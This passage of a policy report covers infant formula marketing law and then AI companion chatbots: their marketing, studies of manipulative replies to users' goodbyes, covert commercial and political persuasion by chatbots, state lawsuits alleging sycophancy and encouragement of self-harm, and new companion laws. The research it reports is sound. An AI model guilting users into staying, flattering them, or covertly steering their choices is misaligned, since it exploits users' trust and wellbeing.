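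Ching and colleagues looked for the same pattern in eleven countries in East Asia and the Pacific by comparing each country's score in 2020 with the amount of formula sold per child in 2019. In the Philippines, which scored 85, companies sold 9 kilograms of standard infant formula per child. In Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which had no legal measures, they sold 54, 33 and 31 kilograms.

The scores accounted for about 30% of the variation between countries in standard, follow-on and special formula, and for almost none of the variation in toddler milk. With only eleven countries, chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong as the first roughly 8% of the time. The analysis did not adjust for income, although four of the five countries without a law were rich and the two with the highest scores, the Philippines and Vietnam, were the poorest in the group. The Australian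 figure is probably too high, because private resellers ship some of the formula sold there to China.

The same study found almost no relationship between paid maternity leave and consumption of standard or follow-on formula. But better evidence from low- and middle-income countries suggests that leave does matter, since each extra month of legislated paid leave was associated with a 5.9 percentage point increase in exclusive breastfeeding. If a comparison of eleven countries can miss the effect of leave, it is also a poor test of marketing laws.

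Comparing one country before and after it passes a law removes only some of these differences. Exclusive breastfeeding in low- and middle-income countries rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year in the first two decades of this century, so a country that passed a law in those years would probably have seen some improvement even without it.

Researchers cannot randomly assign laws to countries, but they have run randomized trials of formula companies' gifts to mothers. In 2000, a Cochrane systematic review by Donnelly and colleagues pooled nine trials, involving 3,730 women, of the packs that North American hospitals gave to mothers going home with a new baby. At every later check, women who received a commercial pack were less likely to be breastfeeding exclusively than those who received a non-commercial pack or none. The review found no evidence that the packs led women who were already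 combining breast and bottle to stop breastfeeding sooner.

In Cebu in the Philippines, free samples declined sharply once the law banned them. Together with the trials, this is good evidence for the ban on samples. The effect of banning advertisements, sponsorship or influencer posts is much less certain. The effect of a whole law on a whole country is also much less certain, but it is probably well above zero and well below 30 percentage points.

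### Prices and the parents who need formula

A ban on promotion can make formula more expensive, because a shop that cannot advertise a lower price has less reason to offer one. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined this in a study of the formula market completed in February 2025. British law bans advertising for infant formula, including price promotions, but allows it for follow-on formula.

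The CMA found that parents often choose a brand soon after the birth, under pressure and with little clear information. Many assume that a more expensive formula is better for the baby, although every infant formula on sale must meet the same nutritional standards. They seldom switch afterwards. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to compete on price, so they focused on building their brands. The CMA estimated during its inquiry that parents could save about £300 a year by switching from a popular brand to a cheaper one.

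The rules on promotion were partly to blame. Shops avoided publicizing low prices for fear of breaking the law, and many did not let customers pay for formula with vouchers or loyalty points. In 2023 the supermarket chain Iceland cut its formula prices and openly defied the rules by announcing the cut. The charity Feed and the newspaper *Metro* campaigned for shops to let families use points and vouchers.

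The CMA did not recommend repealing the ban. It wanted clearer rules so that shops could tell customers about prices, and it wanted to let parents use vouchers and points. It also proposed that hospitals give formula in plain containers, so that a baby's first bottle would not advertise a brand. It decided against recommending a limit on prices. In December 2025 the government said it would let parents use points and vouchers.

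These proposals mostly fit the Code's purpose. Letting mothers buy formula with points earned on other groceries saves them money without promoting a brand. Plain containers would be stricter than the current rules and would weaken the brand loyalty that keeps prices high. Advertised discounts are harder to reconcile with the Code's purpose. They would help families who already use formula, but a temporary offer might also persuade a breastfeeding mother to try it.

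Some parents object more to the message that breastfeeding is superior than to the price. In a study published in 2017, Fallon and colleagues surveyed 890 mothers who were using formula for their young babies. About two-thirds reported feeling guilty, a similar share felt stigmatized, and 76% felt they had to defend their decision. The women had volunteered online, so those with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not test whether the Code was a cause. But the Code requires every tin to state that breastfeeding is superior, and a mother who cannot breastfeed may see that statement several times a day.

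If a health service restricts the companies' advice without offering its own, these parents have less information than before. The government is at fault for this, not the marketing rules, because the Code makes it responsible for providing such information, but parents are less informed either way.

### A treaty on the tobacco model

In the Lancet series, Rollins and colleagues called for a treaty on the marketing of foods for infants and young children. The nearest precedent is WHO's 2003 Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which came into force in 2005 and has 183 parties.

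Article 13 of the convention requires each party to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, or to restrict them as far as its constitution allows. The ban should cover advertising sent abroad as well as domestic advertising, and a party may penalize foreign advertising that enters the country as severely as its own. The Code has no rule on cross-border advertising, which the internet has made far more common. Another article of the convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policy from the industry's commercial interests. A similar rule for formula would have given Thai officials a legal reason to keep companies off the committees that reviewed their bill.

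A treaty can also help a government in legal disputes. When Uruguay required large graphic warnings on cigarettes and limited each brand to a single version, the tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim under an investment treaty. In 2016 the tribunal ruled for Uruguay and cited the tobacco convention as support for the country's measures. Guatemala had no comparable treaty to cite when Gerber resisted its rules on baby food labels. A ratified convention would also have overcome the Philippine Supreme Court's objection that the Senate had never approved the Assembly's resolutions as a treaty.

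The tobacco convention is binding, but no international inspector visits the parties and no court fines them for breaking it. They report on their own progress, and two decades after the Assembly adopted the convention, only about a third of countries had a complete ban on tobacco advertising. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but never ratified it.

The evidence on smoking is mixed too. In 2017, Gravely and colleagues compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell faster where governments had fully adopted more of the convention's main measures. In 2019, Hoffman and colleagues examined cigarette consumption in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015 and found no sign that the worldwide decline had accelerated after 2003. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose above the expected level in poorer ones. Tobacco companies may have responded as formula companies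 did in the 1960s, by looking for growth where rules were weaker. The two studies are compatible if the measures work but the treaty did not cause many more governments to adopt them.

A treaty on formula marketing would probably help most in countries that want strict rules but fear a trade dispute or a lawsuit. It would do less where governments are unwilling to act. The United States voted against even a recommendation in 1981, and the 46 states that still have no legal measure could decline to ratify.

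## How AI companions and persuasive chatbots are promoted, 2023 to 2026

Most AI companion apps are only a few years old. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites a count of 337 companion products that were active and earning money in 2025, more than a third of which had appeared that year. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* puts the number in the app stores at almost 500.

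Few of these apps earn much. Users had spent $221 million on companion apps by July 2025, and the top tenth of the apps took 89% of the revenue, according to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*. General assistants earn far more. ChatGPT took more than $200 million from in-app purchases in July 2026 alone, according to 中华网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a trade report on a Chinese news portal. The same report gives Talkie, one of the most popular companion apps, more than 30 million monthly users and ChatGPT about a billion.

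Among adult users of companion apps, 65% are between 18 and 24 and two-thirds are men. But the highest-earning companion app of 2025 was Lovey-Dovey, which a Japanese company makes for women. Character.AI has claimed 20 million monthly users, and Claypool cites average use of up to 93 minutes a day, 18 minutes more than for TikTok.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and many combine them. Dootchi, a new app popular in Latin America and the United States, is free with advertisements and sells several levels of subscription. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT through advertising, subscriptions and business licenses, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Both advertising and subscriptions give a company a reason to make its chatbot hard to leave, because an app can show more advertisements to a user who stays longer,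 and a subscription brings in money until the user cancels.

Promotion in this market takes three forms. Companies advertise their chatbots to the public. The chatbots send messages that encourage users to stay, pay or come back. Other sellers can pay to have their products promoted in chatbot conversations.

### How companies advertise companions

Linky AI, an app with more than 10 million downloads on Google's store, has advertised heavily on Meta's platforms. Its advertisements offered users a digital girlfriend who looks like "a friend, colleague, or ex". Replika's website calls its product "The AI companion who cares". Character.AI used the slogan "AI that feels alive" until a family brought the first wrongful death suit against it in 2024. One of its advertisements showed several of its characters as real people working in an office. Lovey-Dovey's listing on Google's store promises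 "exciting romantic chats", although the app has a teen rating.

Many of these products are free to try. Meta, Google, Snapchat and X offer free companions or similar chatbots, and Character.AI and OpenAI have free versions.

Executives have presented AI companions as an answer to loneliness. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that AI friends could help people who feel they have too few human ones. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, said on a podcast that there are "billions of lonely people out here" and called this "a very, very cool problem".

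Replika's managers were more cautious. The company's research found that its heaviest users were often struggling with illness, trauma, divorce or job loss. It considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge". Replika still promises someone who is "always on your side", which may attract the same people without making a medical claim.

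### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Some evidence supports the companies' claim over short periods. In a Harvard Business School study, people who talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day over a week felt less lonely afterwards, and talking to it reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but even a small percentage matters for an outcome this serious.

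OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. Those who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Claypool takes this as evidence that companions can worsen loneliness. The finding could equally mean that lonely people talk to chatbots more, as Replika's research on its heaviest users suggests.

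The two studies are compatible, since a conversation may make someone feel better that evening while a habit of such conversations leaves less time for friends. Claypool argues that loneliness prompts people to seek company, so a product that soothes loneliness may also remove their reason to seek it. That is plausible, but a one-week study could not detect such an effect, and four weeks is probably too short as well.

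Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for families, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 for a report published in July 2025. Nearly three-quarters had used an AI companion, and over half used one at least a few times a month. About a third had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. The conversations were as satisfying as those with real friends for 21% and more satisfying for another 10%. Most of the teenagers were still skeptical of the technology.

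In a British survey by the charity Internet Matters, 12% of young people who used AI companions said they did so because they had nobody else to talk to. Among vulnerable children, such as those with disabilities or special educational needs, the share was 23%. Surveys like this one show who uses companions and why, but not whether the users are better or worse off as a result.

### How companions respond to a goodbye

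Some companion apps have features that encourage attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry about their "feelings" once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. Ani, an animated character in xAI's Grok chatbot, opened the conversation by calling the user "my favorite person".

The best evidence on messages that keep users talking comes from how chatbots reply when users try to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, especially after a long conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six companion apps replied to goodbyes. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app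 and classified the replies by hand.

A reply to a user's goodbye counted as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. By this standard, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sent none. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. With Flourish included, the average is 31%.

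The audit does not establish that companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters from the apps' large catalogs, and users create many of Character.AI's characters. A character may beg the user to stay because its creator made it possessive. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either a neutral reply or one of the manipulative ones and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

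| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

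Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint worked by making people curious, while the other replies made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they might with a person.

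The hint was the most effective reply, and it did not make people significantly more likely to give up the app, so a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove the hint.

These effects were small in absolute terms. People spent less than two extra minutes with a chatbot they had just met. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to depend on an established bond. The experiments did not test whether such replies lead to heavier use over weeks or months, which matters more for users' wellbeing.

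### Advertising inside conversations

PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues studied them. An advertisement can appear beside a conversation, where users may recognize it, or the chatbot can recommend the product in its replies. By April 2026 major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots, although some had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

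*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on how well a chatbot can sell. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog of real titles, a fifth of which had secretly been marked as sponsored. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, they were no better than the rest on average, and people choosing without any influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

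When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally, 27% did, which was not a significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61% did. The result was similar for all five language models they tried.

Disclosure did little to reduce this. In one version of the experiment, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored". The share of people who chose a promoted book fell only from 61% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions. It persuaded fewer people (41%), but only 15% noticed any bias.

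People did not seem to regret their choices much. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar instead. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

People are easily persuaded to take a free e-book, especially when they are choosing among thousands of unfamiliar titles. They would probably resist more if they were spending their own money on something important. The chatbot was also a shopping assistant they had never used before, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether a companion would sell more because its user trusts it, or would lose that trust once the user noticed the promotion. Figueroa proposes prohibiting undisclosed promotion in companions' conversations, but the result for labels suggests that disclosure alone would leave most of the influence in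 place.

### Political persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts in experiments involving almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence,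 and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

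When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the subject. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to bring the subject up in conversations about something else. In May 2025 xAI's Grok did this clumsily, inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

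Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler form of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

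Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36, roughly ten times as large.

Part of the explanation is that covert persuasion seldom reached anyone. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Compared with the ordinary version, the covert one raised the share of people who met at least one persuasive mention by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

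0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the average effect but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap must have other causes, including length. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The passing mentions would also have contained far fewer of the factual claims that Hackenburg and colleagues found to be so persuasive.

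Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had talked about a suitable topic in the last 24 hours, the effect of covert mentions was about three times the overall average. That comparison was not randomized, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

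Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the company, because people who used the covert version were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The results of both experiments can therefore be right. A chatbot can be very persuasive once a conversation is about the subject, but it has trouble raising the subject without being noticed. This obstacle is much smaller in commercial persuasion, because a shopper who asks for a recommendation has already raised the subject. It is absent for a companion designed to keep its user in the conversation, because the user raises the subject of leaving by saying goodbye.

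Companions might also be better at covert political persuasion than the assistant was. Participants had used it for only four weeks before the persuasion began, knew they were in a study, and mostly did not use it for friendship. Velez and colleagues also kept their instructions mild to avoid suspicion. A company that trained its model to persuade could have a larger effect, though users would be more likely to notice.

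### Lawsuits over deaths and other harms

Several families and states have sued over harms they attribute to chatbots. In October 2024 the mother of a Florida teenager who had taken his own life sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged him to harm himself. Figueroa notes that the parties settled in principle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

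States began suing over AI chatbots in 2026. Kentucky's case against Character Technologies was the first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The state's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioral addiction, according to Action News Jax (2026).

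On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. According to the states, the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to the product.

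OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide and sex. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the incidents in the lawsuits may all predate that launch. But in October Common Sense Media said some of the new protections did not work as intended, and it urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

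The eight states sued mainly under consumer protection law, which forbids a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that the cases may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. Under this approach, a company's marketing claims may matter as much as its chatbot's behavior. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta over the safety of its platforms for children, and won $942 million in penalties and other relief.

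Proving that a chatbot caused a death is much harder. OpenAI will probably argue that the people in these cases were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. That may be true of many of them, since people in distress look for someone to talk to. ChatGPT also has so many users that some would harm themselves even if it had no effect on anyone. Claypool cites an estimate by Altman that about 1,500 suicidal people may talk to it every week.

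A transcript can prove that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves, which would be a serious failure whatever else was going on in the person's life, but it cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. To estimate how much chatbots raise or lower the risk of self-harm overall, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users, and lawsuits about individual cases do not provide that comparison.

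## The first rules for AI companions, 2023 to 2026

Regulators first dealt with AI companions under laws written for other purposes. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check their ages. It later fined the company €5 million, again partly because of weak age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

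Since then, governments have written rules that apply to companions directly.

| Rule | In force from | Users it protects | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | All | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's disclosure law | November 2025 | All | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | All | Injured users | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if higher |
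| Australia's online safety code | March 2026 | Mainly minors | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | August 2026 | All | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's S9051B | January 2027 | Minors | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
| California's Adam's Law | July 2027 for most duties | Minors | Public prosecutors and injured children | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation |

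### Disclosure laws in New York and California

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. It applies to companies that operate them for people in the state. According to FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes much chatbot legislation, the law's main requirements are that the companion remind users that it is an AI and that the operator have a procedure for detecting talk of self-harm and directing the user to crisis services.

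California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can sustain a relationship over many conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably includes some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. The law excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

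SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also publish their procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For users the operator knows to be minors, the law also requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

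A reminder is easy to provide and check, but it addresses only the risk that a user might mistake the chatbot for a person. People can become attached to a companion even when they know it is not a person.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill on children's chatbots in October 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban. On 10 September 2026, he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

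The law lets operators either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. For apps, operators will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system or the app store that places the user in one of four age brackets. For chatbots on the web, the state's attorney general is writing standards, and under the draft a user's own statement of age does not count as proof. An operator that keeps children out must check ages and explain publicly how, but it avoids nearly all the other duties.

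Before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, operators that admit children must assess how its use could cause physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy, or illegal discrimination. They must describe their methods and cite the public tests they consulted. An operator that used only public tests must justify not running others. All these operators must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks they found.

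The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over, and it sends no push notifications. A child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

Other provisions concern what the chatbot tells a child. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent it from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, praising the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking breaks. It must not ask for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This last rule is one of the few anywhere that directly addresses companions as sellers.

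Adam's Law also limits advertising. An operator may not target advertisements using what a child reveals in conversation, except for an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during that session. If a child mentions wanting new running shoes, the operator can show an advertisement for shoes but cannot store that interest in a profile. The operator may also use the child's age, approximate location and device to target advertisements, and it must label every advertisement clearly.

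Independent auditors will check compliance every two years, starting by 1 January 2029. The operator chooses and pays the auditor, who certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same timetable, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill on AI auditors takes effect.

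Until 2032, both also exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. All companion apps combined had earned less than half that amount by July 2025, so few if any companies that make only companions will need an audit before 2032. The early audits will mostly examine large companies with general assistants.

A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 per affected child. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over breaches of most of the safeguards, but financial harm must exceed $1,000.

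Read literally, the two California laws give children less specific protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements do not start until 1 July.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. Its text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. In summary, the chatbot may not:

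- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- present statements as its personal opinions, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions without being asked
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
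- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- produce sexually explicit material

A chatbot that follows all twelve rules is hardly a companion, because it cannot remember a child's worries from yesterday or tell the child that they are friends. California lets parents relax some of its defaults. New York's text has no such exception, but it does exempt customer service bots and narrow technical tools if they cannot discuss anything else.

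Adults who do not prove their age also get the children's version, because the law lets operators provide these features only to users whose age they have checked. Operators must offer more than one way of checking, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the original bill would have let injured users sue for punitive damages. The attorney general can seek fines, repayment of profits, and the destruction of illegally obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. For a large company, losing an algorithm could cost far more than the fines.

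Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that with several of the broader terms it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If a thirteen-year-old asks which of two poems is better, the chatbot's answer could count as a personal opinion. The attorney general can settle such questions by regulation, but until then cautious companies may make their chatbots unhelpful or exclude minors altogether.

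### Laws in other American states

At least seven other states have passed chatbot laws, which Protzmann compares in *AI Chatbot Companions*. The laws of Connecticut and Washington, both in force from January 2027, come closest to covering the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. They restrict techniques that prolong a minor's use, including a chatbot's pretense of distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user tries to leave. But the hint that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments involved no pretended emotion, so a regulator would have to rely on the laws' more general wording about manipulative techniques.

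Oregon lets injured people sue for $1,000 per violation, while Georgia authorizes civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. Colorado requires operators of public conversational AI services to estimate users' ages, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to meet California's requirements.

Two bills in Congress would create national rules. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for teenagers and ban the use of minors' data to target advertising. The GUARD Act would keep minors away from AI companions entirely. Congress had passed neither when Protzmann wrote.

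### Australia, the European Union and China

Australian industry associations drafted the country's online safety code, and the eSafety Commissioner made it enforceable by registering it. The code requires services, including companion chatbots, to keep children away from sexually explicit material and content that promotes self-harm or suicide. Depending on the risk, a company may have to check users' ages. The code mainly addresses harmful content, which helps explain why Fraser and colleagues found it weak on unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots.

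The European Union's AI Act applies to companions through two general provisions. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort people's behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children, and an authority need not prove that the company intended to manipulate anyone if that was the effect. But significant harm is a high threshold. A nightly message that keeps someone chatting for another minute would not meet it unless the authority could connect the pattern to serious harm. Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

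The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative interface design, addictive features and influencer marketing, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act would not bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from adopting the replacement of social contact or the creation of dependence as a design goal. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors, and let users of any age leave easily. The rule on leaving is simpler than Washington's or Connecticut's because a regulator would not have to decide whether a plea to stay was manipulative.

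### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they limit harm to children.

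The FTC used its power to conduct studies under section 6(b) of its founding law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that companies must answer the agency's questions, but that the agency does not use the answers for law enforcement. Such a study usually ends in a staff report, which may influence later cases. As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published one on companions.

The agency has since begun a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers. It confirmed this on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation followed reports of AI agents escaping test environments and carrying out cyberattacks, so its subject is much broader than companionship.

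### Federal pressure on the states

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress and President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget package. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that several Republican senators opposed the moratorium, some calling it a "giveaway to Big Tech". The Senate removed it from the package by 99 votes to 1.

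In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to override them. But it told officials not to propose overriding state protections for children. This exception gives states a good reason to present companion laws as child protection, though many were already doing so.

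Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more than before. By August, legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills.

Two later federal proposals could still affect state companion laws. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC warned that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The argument seems weak against most companion laws, since a chatbot that stops claiming to be human becomes less deceptive. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a draft bill would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models". That wording may not cover rules on how a company offers a chatbot to children,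 but operators could argue that it covers a ban on flattery, because they would have to retrain a model to comply.

### Free speech

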